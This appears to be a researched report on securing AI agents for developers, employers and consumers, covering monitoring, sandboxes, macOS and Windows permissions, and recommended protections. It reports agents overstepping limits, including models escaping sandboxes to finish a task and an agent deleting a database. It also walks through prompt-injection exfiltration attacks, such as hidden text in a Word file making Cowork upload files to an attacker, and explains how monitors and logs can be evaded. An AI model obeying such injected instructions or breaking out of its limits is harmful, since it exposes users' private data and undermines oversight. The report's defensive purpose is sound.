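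In real use, Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false alarms and 34% to be real problems. The rest mostly came from authorised security testing. The share of real problems is far higher than one alarm in 4,800, probably because most of them were passwords and keys that staff had exposed by accident, which happens much more often than a hijacking.

The alerts often came after the password had already left the company. Uber responded by adding a filter that checks each prompt for passwords and keys before the agent sends it. The filter made 206 correct detections and 6 false ones. Simple pattern matching is enough here because many keys have a recognisable form, but it wouldn't catch an agent that sends an ordinary-looking contract to the wrong person.

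The logs are in the user's own account, so a hijacked agent with a shell could presumably alter them before the next hourly collection. Developers who work alone can read the same logs if they know where to look. Most consumers have no security team and no reason to open a log file. Cowork's virtual machine limits what an agent can damage, but it may also hide the agent's commands from security software on the laptop, since Canale and Soulis note that processes inside a virtual machine are invisible from the host computer.

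### Watching the network

Network monitoring can reveal an unusually large upload or a connection to an unfamiliar address, but encryption usually hides what the agent sent. The destination may also be unclear, because many AI services share a delivery network with unrelated sites and some agents reach their model through a relay with a harmless-looking name. An agent that uses a model on the same computer may produce no outside traffic.

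Canale and Soulis's detector identifies some services by checking which domain names the computer has recently looked up. In their test, Windows kept those names for only one to five minutes, but the detector normally runs once an hour. Only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently.

Knowing where an agent sends data isn't always enough to reveal an attack. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork sent the files to Anthropic's own service, so a monitor would have had to detect that the upload used the attacker's account.

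An employer can route agents' traffic through a gateway that inspects requests before forwarding them. Uber's team considered this but preferred to read the logs on each laptop, because a gateway requires changes to the agents' software and misses much of the context. A gateway also can't inspect traffic from computers that don't use it, such as an employee's own computer at home.

Muse customers get a network check from Sentinel without setting anything up. A developer who runs OpenClaw directly on a laptop may have no equivalent. It is unclear whether Sentinel can recognise a harmful email to an address the user often writes to. Axios also reports that Meta's executives know people may approve Sentinel's requests without thinking.

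### Auditing the settings

A settings audit can find a weakness before anyone attacks. OpenClaw's *Security* describes a single command that checks an installation for known problems, rates their severity and can repair some of them. The audit can find a control page that is open to the internet, but it can't detect whether the agent is currently following a stranger's instructions. It also works only if the owner runs it.

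Employers can collect similar evidence from many machines. Configuration files show which agents and MCP servers are present, even when none is running. They can also show that an agent's model address has changed, which may mean the agent is sending its conversations through an unknown relay. Canale and Soulis' detector reads these files every hour but doesn't read the content of conversations. When it finds an unapproved agent, it asks the employee to acknowledge a notice but doesn't block the agent. The version they tested reads only settings in the user's profile, so it misses MCP servers that a project declares in its own folder.

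Attackers have good reason to change an agent's settings, as Zenity Labs did with OpenClaw's SOUL.md file. Comparing the file with a trusted copy could have revealed the change. Claude Code limits which settings a stranger's repository can change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode in a terminal session, and if the file specifies bypass mode, the session starts with manual approval instead.

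Consumers who use a hosted agent have few files to audit. The closest equivalent is the list of connected apps and permissions, which may show an account they forgot to disconnect but not an instruction hidden in an email.

### Monitoring by the vendor

A vendor can compare activity across accounts, which neither a single user nor a single employer can do. If agents in 300 unrelated households suddenly try to upload tax returns to the same address, the pattern is suspicious even if each upload might have an innocent explanation. Such comparisons could be especially useful for protecting consumers, because many share the same default settings.

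There is little public evidence of how well vendor monitoring works. Anthropic's figures on flagged Claude Code sessions don't show how many hijacked agents its safety system finds or misses. People who run OpenClaw with a model on their own computer get no such monitoring, because no vendor receives their conversations.

To judge whether an agent is doing what its user asked, the vendor has to process both the request and the agent's actions. For a household, this data may include medical letters, arguments with relatives and bank statements. Automated checks can limit how much of it a person reads, but in the earlier example, a vendor that reviewed every alarm would expose 200,000 moments of user activity a day to its staff, most of them innocent.

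Meta's policies forbid it from looking inside users' Muse machines, but Meta vice president David Singleton admitted that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios reports that Meta can use what people ask its models unless they opt out. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the data on the machine with its advertising systems, but customers mostly can't verify this.

Meta plans to release a "Confidential VM" for Muse later in 2026. It would encrypt the machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read its contents. That would protect the user from a curious employee or a change of policy, but would also prevent Meta's security staff from examining a suspected hijacking unless the user helped them. Sentinel could presumably still check actions inside the machine.

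Employees give up privacy too, but usually on work accounts. Uber's system stores prompts and the agents' reasoning for 13 months, removes passwords where it can and lets only security staff see the records. Uber's legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before it was deployed. Employees may still dislike having their personal questions to the agent stored for that long.

### What an employer can see of Muse

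Uber can investigate Claude Code sessions because the logs are on laptops it manages. Muse keeps its record in Meta's cloud, where the user can see what the agent has done and plans to do. When Columbus tested Muse in September 2026, he found no equivalent for employers. Neither the product nor Meta's launch documents showed an administrator's console, a way to export the record to a company's security systems, or a link to tools that prevent data leaks. Meta didn't answer his questions before publication.

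A company can sometimes spot Muse through the accounts employees connect to it. When an employee links an account through OAuth, the system behind many "allow this app" screens, the service records the permission, and an administrator can often see it. But an employee can instead give Muse an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another. This creates no OAuth permission, so a security team that checks only those permissions won't see the connection.

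In one test, Columbus connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet and asked it to add some business news, which took nine seconds. He used a personal account, so the test doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected the activity. He recommends that security teams also check where staff have created API keys and what the connected services logged. From those logs, a team may learn that someone read 400 customer files with a valid key, but not what the employee asked Muse to do or whether a hidden instruction changed the task.

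## How far do sandboxes and operating-system permissions limit the damage?

Sandboxes and operating-system permissions put some files, programs and internet addresses out of the agent's reach. Unlike a detector, they don't have to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. The limits hold even if an attacker has fooled the model and nobody has noticed.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox would have prevented the theft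 by blocking either the upload or access to the credentials, but little else would have helped.

In the loss formula, a more resistant model lowers s, the share of attacks that succeed. Containment mostly lowers d and w, the losses from each success, because an attacker who takes over the agent can reach less to steal or destroy. It also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes, since an agent that can open only one folder can't delete another, even if it misreads a request.

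### What each limit removes

Suppose an agent is tidying a downloads folder, and a PDF there contains hidden instructions to find the owner's tax returns and upload them. The attack needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

With a file boundary, the operating system blocks the agent from opening anything outside its permitted folders. The tax returns are safe if they are stored elsewhere, but a bank statement in the downloads folder isn't if the agent may use that folder. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to check where the shortcut leads before allowing access. Cowork can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files there but not delete them. The no-delete setting might prevent a loss like Davidov's, but an agent that can edit a photograph can still overwrite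 it.

Giving an agent its own user account separates it from the owner in the same way that accounts keep two people's files apart on a shared computer. The agent doesn't inherit the owner's documents or saved browser logins, so it loses most of the access it would have automatically under the owner's account. Investigators can also tell from the computer's records whether the person or the agent opened a file.

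A container gives a program its own view of files, other programs and the network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes full control inside it still needs a flaw in the software that runs it to reach the rest of the computer. Both keep the agent away from private data unless someone copies it into them or connects it. Neither blocks the network unless someone sets it up that way.

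A network allowlist specifies the only internet addresses an agent may contact. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files, but restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. A hijacked agent inside the sandbox might still read a user's tax returns, but would have no direct way to send them anywhere.

If an agent never receives an account's credentials, such as a password or key, an attacker who controls the agent can't steal them from it. Cowork, for example, leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with fewer rights. But if the agent can use the account through other software, the attacker can too, until someone disconnects the agent from the account.

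| Limit | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| File boundary | Private data outside the chosen folders | Everything inside them |
| Separate account | The owner's files and saved logins | Whatever the owner shares with that account |
| Container or virtual machine | Private data on the rest of the computer | Shared folders, and the network unless blocked |
| Network allowlist | Most ways to send data out | Everything the allowed sites can do |
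| Credentials out of reach | Passwords and keys that an attacker could copy | Misuse of accounts while they are connected |

Sandboxes and operating-system permissions don't reliably keep untrusted content away from the agent. An allowlist can block most web pages, but a malicious PDF may already be in the folder that the user wants the agent to tidy.

Exceptions can also weaken a sandbox. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside it. The first version of Cowork avoided this by putting the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where nothing could grant an exception. But Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop that runs the model outside the virtual machine and kept the agent's commands inside.

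Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with programs on the user's computer, so the virtual machine no longer limits what those servers can do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* adds that Cowork browses with the user's own copy of Chrome, including on sites where the user is signed in, and that its web search and page-fetching tools bypass the network limits. A user who knows only that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" could easily think that more of it runs there than actually does.

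### What agents could borrow from operating systems

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* proposes treating the model the same way, as an untrusted user whose every action must go through the harness. The harness acts as the kernel and enforces the rules even when the model attempts something they forbid.

The paper applies three old principles to agents. Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs, so a skill that fetches the weather can't read email. Isolation means keeping tasks apart, so the output of one tool doesn't automatically become input for every later one. Mediation means putting every sensitive action through a check the agent can't avoid. A rule against opening a website does little if the agent can reach the same site with a shell command.

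The researchers looked for these protections in four open-source agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritizes security; Nanobot, a deliberately small agent; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one shared conversation, and none isolated one tool's results from another's. The code that decided which files an agent could open had no more protection than the code that handled incoming messages. Only NemoClaw filtered network traffic comprehensively. Most agents kept simple logs that a malicious skill could overwrite, which would also hamper investigations by an employer's security team.

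The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each agent. In 11, the attacker could already send the agent messages, and in the other 5 the attacker used a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature.

| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Successful attacks | Successes among the 5 sandbox tests |
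|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None, the default | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| IronClaw | Around most tools | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot | Switched on by the researchers | 7 of 15 | 0 |

The last column covers attempts to change the agent's code or settings, read its internal instructions, and steal passwords from the computer. Sandboxes stopped nearly all of these attempts, with two exceptions caused by small gaps.

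But two attacks worked on every agent. One user could get private information that another had given the agent, and an outsider could make the agent message somebody who had never contacted it. NemoClaw's network filter blocked visits to arbitrary websites but not these messages, presumably because the agent can't work without its chat service. In a household, a sandbox could therefore protect the passwords on the family laptop, but the agent could still tell one relative what another had written to it.

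These results depend on the model more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main test used Qwen3.5, which did almost anything it was asked. When the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked. They hadn't reworded the attacks for the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. On IronClaw, changing the model only reduced the successes from seven to six. OpenClaw's trust model assumes that everyone who can message an agent is trusted, so many of these attacks fall outside what the project promises to prevent.

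### How files left Cowork's virtual machine

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out, as PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated in January 2026. A hypothetical user gives Cowork a folder of property documents, then uploads a Word file found online that supposedly explains how to analyse them. The file contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. Cowork follows them and sends a loan estimate, with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without ever asking for approval.

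The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. A similar attack also worked in a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to be more resistant to injections.

The agent never left the virtual machine and read only files that the user shared. The allowlist included Anthropic's service because Cowork can't work without it. The filter checked only the destination, not whose account would receive the files.

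Putting a site on an allowlist lets an agent use everything that site offers, including file uploads. Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to think of the list as a set of safe destinations.

PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had already found this weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic promised an update to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

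Anthropic has since fixed this route. A proxy inside the virtual machine now inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as the virtual machine software held up well, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

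The fix covers only one destination. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis by the security vendor Pluto Security, found that the proxy inspects only traffic to Anthropic and allows connections to GitHub and two large collections of software packages without inspecting them. Anyone can open an account on these sites and publish files, so an attacker's account there could in principle receive stolen data too, although this is an inference from how the sites work.

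Removing those sites would be safer, but then the agent couldn't install many of the programs it uses. A developer may know that a project needs only one package site, but someone who asks for a chart of their household spending won't know which sites the agent will need.

### Windows: rules written by the agent's developer

Microsoft has spent about a year building ways to give agents on Windows fewer rights than the accounts that start them.

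The first was Agent Workspace, a separate desktop where an agent works under its own Windows account while the owner keeps using the computer. *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* (Maruccia) described an early preview in which agents could get limited access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. Those folders hold most of what a typical household would mind losing, so the step where the owner consents to access matters more than the separate desktop. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) reported that an agent account starts with limited permissions and gets access to what the user explicitly provides. On October 5, 2026, Shivam described these accounts and workspaces as still in development.

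Two days later, Microsoft released a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The agent's developer writes a list of the files and network addresses the agent needs, Windows enforces the list, and the agent can't change it. MXC offers several levels of isolation:

- A process container restricts one program and what it can reach. It is the lightest option and suits coding agents that run many short commands.
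- A session container gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, much like Agent Workspace.
- A Linux container runs Linux tools on a Windows computer.
- A micro-VM, a small virtual machine for riskier work, is still experimental.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) supports the strongest option by citing research that shows models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Escapes can happen without an attack, as Anthropic has seen its own models break out of a sandbox to finish a task.

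Strict rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* explains that developers can run a container in a learning mode, which blocks and records forbidden actions, or in a permissive mode, which records them but allows them. A developer can use the record to give the agent access to a file it needs, while a consumer would see only that the agent had failed.

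Windows doesn't require every agent to use MXC. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and NVIDIA's OpenShell as compatible, and Anthropic among the companies that plan to support it. An agent whose maker hasn't adopted MXC or built its own sandbox still runs with all the user's rights, and most buyers couldn't easily tell.

Employers don't yet get the full benefit either. At the October release, Microsoft had postponed the controls that would let administrators set their own limits and the identity system that separates an agent's activity from an employee's. Administrators have more control over Linux containers that developers start themselves. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that administrators can switch this feature off or restrict where its software comes from.

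The same release lets Microsoft's security software record which programs, files and connections a container uses. Security teams can't monitor Cowork's virtual machine live in this way. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that these aren't equivalent to live monitoring.

Some agents add their own permission settings. According to Shivam, OpenClaw's Windows installer offers read-only, standard and full access. With read-only access, the agent can't run commands, but it can see the screen. It can therefore see private information, such as an open bank statement, even though the setting's name suggests safety.

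### macOS: permissions granted by the user

Apple's controls on file access in macOS apply to every app and depend mostly on what the user allows. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, an app needs the user's consent to read the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders or iCloud Drive. Access to the entire disk requires a stronger permission, which the user can grant only in the system settings.

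This stronger permission, Full Disk Access, covers all files on the computer, including Mail, Messages, Safari data and backups. Apple created it mainly for backup programs, which have to copy everything. An agent with the same permission can also interpret what it reads and act on it.

Developers may give an agent Full Disk Access on macOS without meaning to. Command-line tools have no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS uses the permissions of the app that started them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) says that many people give the Terminal app Full Disk Access for this reason. A developer who did so years ago for another tool has presumably given the same access to every agent they now start from Terminal.

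Consumers usually encounter Full Disk Access when an app asks for it. When an app tries to read a protected file, macOS blocks it and adds the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, the app can then send the user to that screen and ask them to turn the switch on. Turning it on exposes the whole disk, even if the agent needed only one conversation.

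In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., noticed that Muse's Mac app could read his messages, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta denied that Muse had bypassed any permissions, and said that it can read Messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector, so Aten must have agreed to it. It is unclear from the published accounts who is right. But if Meta is, Aten shared his private messages without realising it, and less technical users could easily do the same.

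On October 2, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that users didn't fully understand, and that increasingly autonomous agents would make this much riskier. It didn't name Muse. Apple also pointed out that access to messages affects the people at the other end of the conversation, according to the statement reprinted in No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning*. Those people never agreed to let an agent read what they wrote, and no setting on their own devices can prevent it.

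Apple added new controls to the second test version of macOS 27.3 in mid-November. Before granting an app Full Disk Access, users now see a screen saying that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. The screen also lists what the app could do, such as read, change, delete and export all their data. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* notes that users can still grant access.

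The narrower permissions in the same test version seem more useful than the warning. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that the approval process encourages users to share specific folders instead of the whole disk. Users can also let an agent control Mail but not Messages, or require it to ask each time. An agent confined to one folder stays confined even if its owner never thinks about it again, whereas a warning, like any permission prompt, works only if it changes someone's mind.

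A new symbol appears in the Mac menu bar whenever one app controls another. Some early testers already want to hide it because it also appears for harmless programs that arrange windows, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026).

These changes affect only new requests. An agent that was given Full Disk Access in September keeps it after the update unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. The controls were still in testing in mid-November, and IBTimes Australia expected a public release in December.

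| | Windows 11 | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The agent's developer, with employer controls to follow | The user, for each app |
| Which agents they cover | Those built to use MXC | All apps, with command-line tools covered through the app that starts them |
| Main weakness | An agent can run without MXC | One approval can expose the whole disk |
| Status in autumn 2026 | MXC released October 7 | Basic permissions long established, new controls in testing |

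Apple's system protects more people by default because it doesn't depend on each agent's developer adopting it. Microsoft's can protect users better when developers adopt it, because a rule written for a particular task can be much stricter than any a consumer is likely to choose. A careful vendor could do the equivalent on a Mac, as Anthropic did by running Cowork's commands in a virtual machine.

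### Cloud machines protect the disk but not the accounts

An agent on a computer in the vendor's data centre can't read or delete files on the user's laptop unless the user connects the two. If an attacker takes over the agent, the vendor can discard the machine and start a clean one. Microsoft sells such machines to employers as Windows 365 for Agents and describes them as disposable.

Even in a sandbox, an agent with access to the user's account can put private data at risk. Rehberger's original attack took place entirely in the cloud. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he had Claude find the user's most recent conversation, save it as a file in its temporary container, and upload it to an attacker's account. The container had no connection to the user's disk, but the attack could still expose private information because people tell chatbots about their health,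 work and marriages.

Connected accounts increase the risk. If a hijacked agent deletes a year of email, the messages disappear from the mail provider's servers whether the agent ran on a laptop or in a data centre. Destroying the cloud machine afterwards doesn't bring them back. A desktop app can also reconnect the cloud agent to the laptop, and the flaw Wardle found in Muse's Mac app exposed what users had linked this way.

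A dedicated computer at home has the same limitation. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that people buying Mac Minis for their agents have contributed to a shortage. A separate computer protects the files on the owner's main one, but signing the agent in to their usual mailbox gives it access to much of their private information again.

Narrower permissions can protect an account much as a file boundary protects files. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't delete its messages or use it to send a stranger a bank statement. The agent's network access would still need to be limited, because it could send what it had read by another route. Read-only access is available only if both the mail provider and the agent's vendor offer it, and a virtual machine can't add it.

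### Why the same sandbox costs some people more

A sandbox can save a developer time. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask permission for actions that couldn't reach anything important. A developer's work is usually in one project folder and needs only a few internet addresses. If the sandbox blocks something legitimate, the developer can read the error and add an exception.

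Those exceptions can accumulate, and developers also open folders that strangers have prepared. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran something before the user agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a project's settings file could start the attacker's code as soon as the developer opened the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes such files.

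Employees can leave the exceptions to an administrator. In Cowork, for example, a company can specify which folders its staff may share with the agent. Someone who needs another folder then has to ask for it and wait, and an employee with a deadline may be tempted to use a private agent instead.

Consumers usually can't write exceptions, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on users to approve each command. But consumers' tasks often cross any sensible boundary. In Shivam's example, the user wants the agent to check an invoice against an email and a spreadsheet, then draft a reply. The agent can't do this without access to the files and mailbox, and if it can also send the reply, it has the whole trifecta.

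The earlier example of 500 compromised consumers shows how much this matters. Without a sandbox, each loses $400, for a total of $200,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sandbox reduces the loss to $20 for people whose agent can reach only one folder, but makes no difference to people who have connected their mailbox and most of their files. If 10% of the victims have granted that broader access, the total is:

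50 × $400 + 450 × $20 = $29,000

If 70% have granted it, the total is:

350 × $400 + 150 × $20 = $143,000

The same sandbox reduces losses by about 86% in the first case and 29% in the second. The real reduction would probably be smaller in both cases, because an agent with a mailbox also receives more text from strangers, so people whose agents have broader access are likely to be a larger share of victims than of customers.

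## Which protections suit developers, employees and consumers?

A developer can build a sandbox, and an employer can pay someone to maintain one, but most consumers will use whatever protections come with the product. A protection therefore suits a group only if someone can choose it, keep it working and pay for it.

| Group | Recommended protections | Who maintains them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
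| Developers | Disposable environments, short-lived and narrow credentials, review before release | The developer or team | Set-up time and slower releases |
| Employees | An inventory of agents, managed settings, approved add-ons | The IT or security team | Staff time, sometimes a higher-tier plan |
| Consumers | Safe defaults, fixed limits on actions, undo | The vendor | Missing features and storage for copies |

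The evidence comes from incidents, small experiments and expert advice. It supports some individual protections fairly well, but includes no trial of any complete set.

### Disposable machines and narrow keys for developers

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that holds one project and that the developer deletes when the job is done. In the 0din attack, the attacker got a shell with all the developer's rights. In a disposable environment without saved logins, that shell would have reached one project's code and little else. Deleting the environment also removes anything the attacker left inside it, such as a scheduled task.

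The tests of four open-source agents support this item, since sandboxes stopped nearly all attempts to steal passwords or change an agent's settings. But an attacker could still alter the project's code, which the developer would then move out of the environment along with their other work.

The best official advice on credentials is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together. They recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done, and limiting each key to the resources and operations the job needs.

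Making credentials expire quickly and limiting what they can access protect against different problems. A key that lasts an hour is useless to a thief who tries it the next day. Expiry wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent needed only one request with a valid token to delete it. A token limited to a different project would have prevented the deletion. Goel's small experiment also supports keeping credentials out of the agent's environment.

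The third item, having a person review code before its release, mainly protects the people who install the software. The unauthorised Cline release, for example, gave developers a second agent they had never evaluated. A blog post quoted by Krebs on Security compares this to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

A review works best if the publishing service enforces it by requiring a second person's approval before each release. Otherwise, someone with a stolen publishing password can skip the review. There is no good figure for how many malicious releases this rule would stop, and reviewers do miss things. But a team that releases once a week can spend half an hour reviewing each release, while nobody could spend that long on each of a hundred permission prompts a day.

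Employers and the sites that distribute packages have good reason to require these protections, because much of the loss from a compromised developer can fall on other people.

### An inventory first for employees

An employer can't apply settings to an agent it doesn't know about. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Walt Powell, a security adviser at the IT company CDW, wrote in his newsletter that OpenClaw may not appear in a company's code repositories or application lists, because staff can install it without building anything around it.

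In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Krishanu Borah recommends recording where each agent runs, which connectors it has and what data it can reach. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. But the six agencies similarly recommend that organisations keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that aren't in it.

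Once an employer has found its agents, it can lock their settings. For Anthropic's products, Borah suggests disabling bypass mode, blocking access to credential files and limiting the folders that staff can share. Employees could avoid these rules by signing in with a personal account, so he also recommends a network rule that admits only the company's own accounts. That rule has no effect on a home computer outside the company's network.

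Small firms get less protection. According to Borah, only Anthropic's Enterprise plan has the full set of organisation controls, the Team plan starts with permissive settings, and the individual plans have no organisation controls at all. If five people in an office each use their own subscription, they have much the same protection as consumers, but they handle a company's data.

Administrators also have to watch for changes to default settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) describes a combined Anthropic product in which a chat can turn into an agent that runs code in a cloud sandbox. The product was off by default for existing organisations but was due to switch on by default on November 16. An employer that decided against agents in October would have had to check that decision again within weeks.

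For add-ons, the agencies advise keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. The version matters because an attacker can add malicious code in an update. If staff need only 30 skills, an employer can also have someone read every one, whereas public collections are so large that they depend on scanners that disagree with each other.

### What governments have advised

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. CNCERT/CC, China's cybersecurity response centre, gave similar advice to authorities, state enterprises and banks. Anyone who uses OpenClaw at work must report it, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

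Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes a warning, though its headline uses the stronger word "bans". It also reports that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines and that China's central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

Some Chinese local governments were promoting OpenClaw during the same period. Thousands of people had attended a February training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's municipal health commission. Given this promotion, a simple ban might have pushed the software onto private laptops, where employers couldn't see it. A duty to report its use at least lets employers start an inventory.

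In their May 2026 guidance, which doesn't single out a product, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, never to give them broad access, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Few AI office assistants could meet that standard, because a work mailbox almost always contains something sensitive. The agencies are cautious partly because they consider current methods of testing agents immature.

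The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to DIGIT, the centre wants organisations to decide first how much independence an agent needs. It also wants them to remain able to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone, which shows why an off switch needs testing before an emergency.

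This is all expert advice, and the agencies give no measurements of how much each item reduces losses. Most of it assumes an organisation has staff to follow it. One exception is the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents*, which lists private individuals among those at risk if they connect an assistant to email, shopping or smart-home accounts.

ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* describes a risk that consumers could hardly manage by themselves. Hidden instructions can make an agent write a link that contains private data, such as a key. Telegram or Discord may then open the link automatically to show a preview, which sends the data to the attacker. Because the user does not have to click, warning people about suspicious links would not help. A vendor could prevent the leak by turning off previews for the agent's messages.

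### Safe defaults for consumers

Default settings for consumers must be safe for people who never change them. OpenClaw's Windows installer instead offers users a choice of three profiles. Shivam reports that Standard, the middle one, lets the agent run commands and edit files, while Full access adds the camera, location and browser control.

Standard already includes a shell, though a beginner might choose it as a cautious compromise. Moving from Read-only to Standard therefore matters more for the safety of files than moving from Standard to Full. A beginner would learn more from a label such as "can delete your files" than from "Standard". Developers can make better use of the installer's separate switches, which let them, for example, require a prompt for each screen capture while always allowing another action.

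Agents should also be easy to remove. Some anxious beginners in China reportedly had to pay to get an agent off their devices (Global Voices, *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw*, 2026). In Duet, a hosted product, disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the agent has already stored in its memory, so a user who disconnects a mailbox for privacy also has to reset the memory.

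### Actions that approval can't unlock

A fixed limit holds even if the user agrees to remove it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account, even with the user's approval. Duet needs the user's approval for each payment or new account, including when it works in the background.

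Such a ban guards against all the other checks failing at once. A forged email can mislead the model, the classifier can misclassify the action as something the user wanted, and a busy user can tap "approve". A bank transfer is also hard to reverse. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink of the financial-planning company Wealth.com says there is "no undo button on a wire transfer".

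The Indian Express reports that, despite the ban, Duet can still buy things through two payment services if the user approves each purchase. An attacker could therefore try for a purchase instead of a transfer. But the approval request shows the action, the destination and the content, and a retired teacher can judge "pay $900 to this shop" much more easily than a shell command.

Claude Code gives developers a weaker version of this protection. Anthropic says its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but a developer who wants to do this can leave auto mode or run the command personally. That option makes sense for someone who can read the command. Duet's users are less likely to need it and more likely to use it for the wrong reason.

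Duet places a fixed limit on an agent's actions, whereas the broker Robinhood places one on the amount of money at risk. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* explains that customers can let an agent buy and sell shares from an account they fund separately, and that they are responsible for every trade. A customer who puts in $500 therefore has roughly $500 at risk.

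Limits on amounts work only if software enforces them. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee built with $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days, it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it had, which the bot reported was about $250,000. A cap of $100 per transfer would have kept the loss to $100, even if the model had made the same mistake.

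### Undo within 24 hours

Google's Gemini for Mac copies every file it touches, so the user can recover from a mistake. The app deletes the copies after 24 hours, or sooner if the user is satisfied with the result and starts another task, according to TechRadar.

This suits consumers because they don't have to set anything up or predict which command will go wrong. It would probably help someone like Baude, who was using his lecture notes and would soon notice they were missing. It would help much less with old photographs. If the owner opens a folder once a year, the chance of noticing the loss in time falls from about 8% with iCloud's 30 days to about 0.3% with one day (1 ÷ 365).

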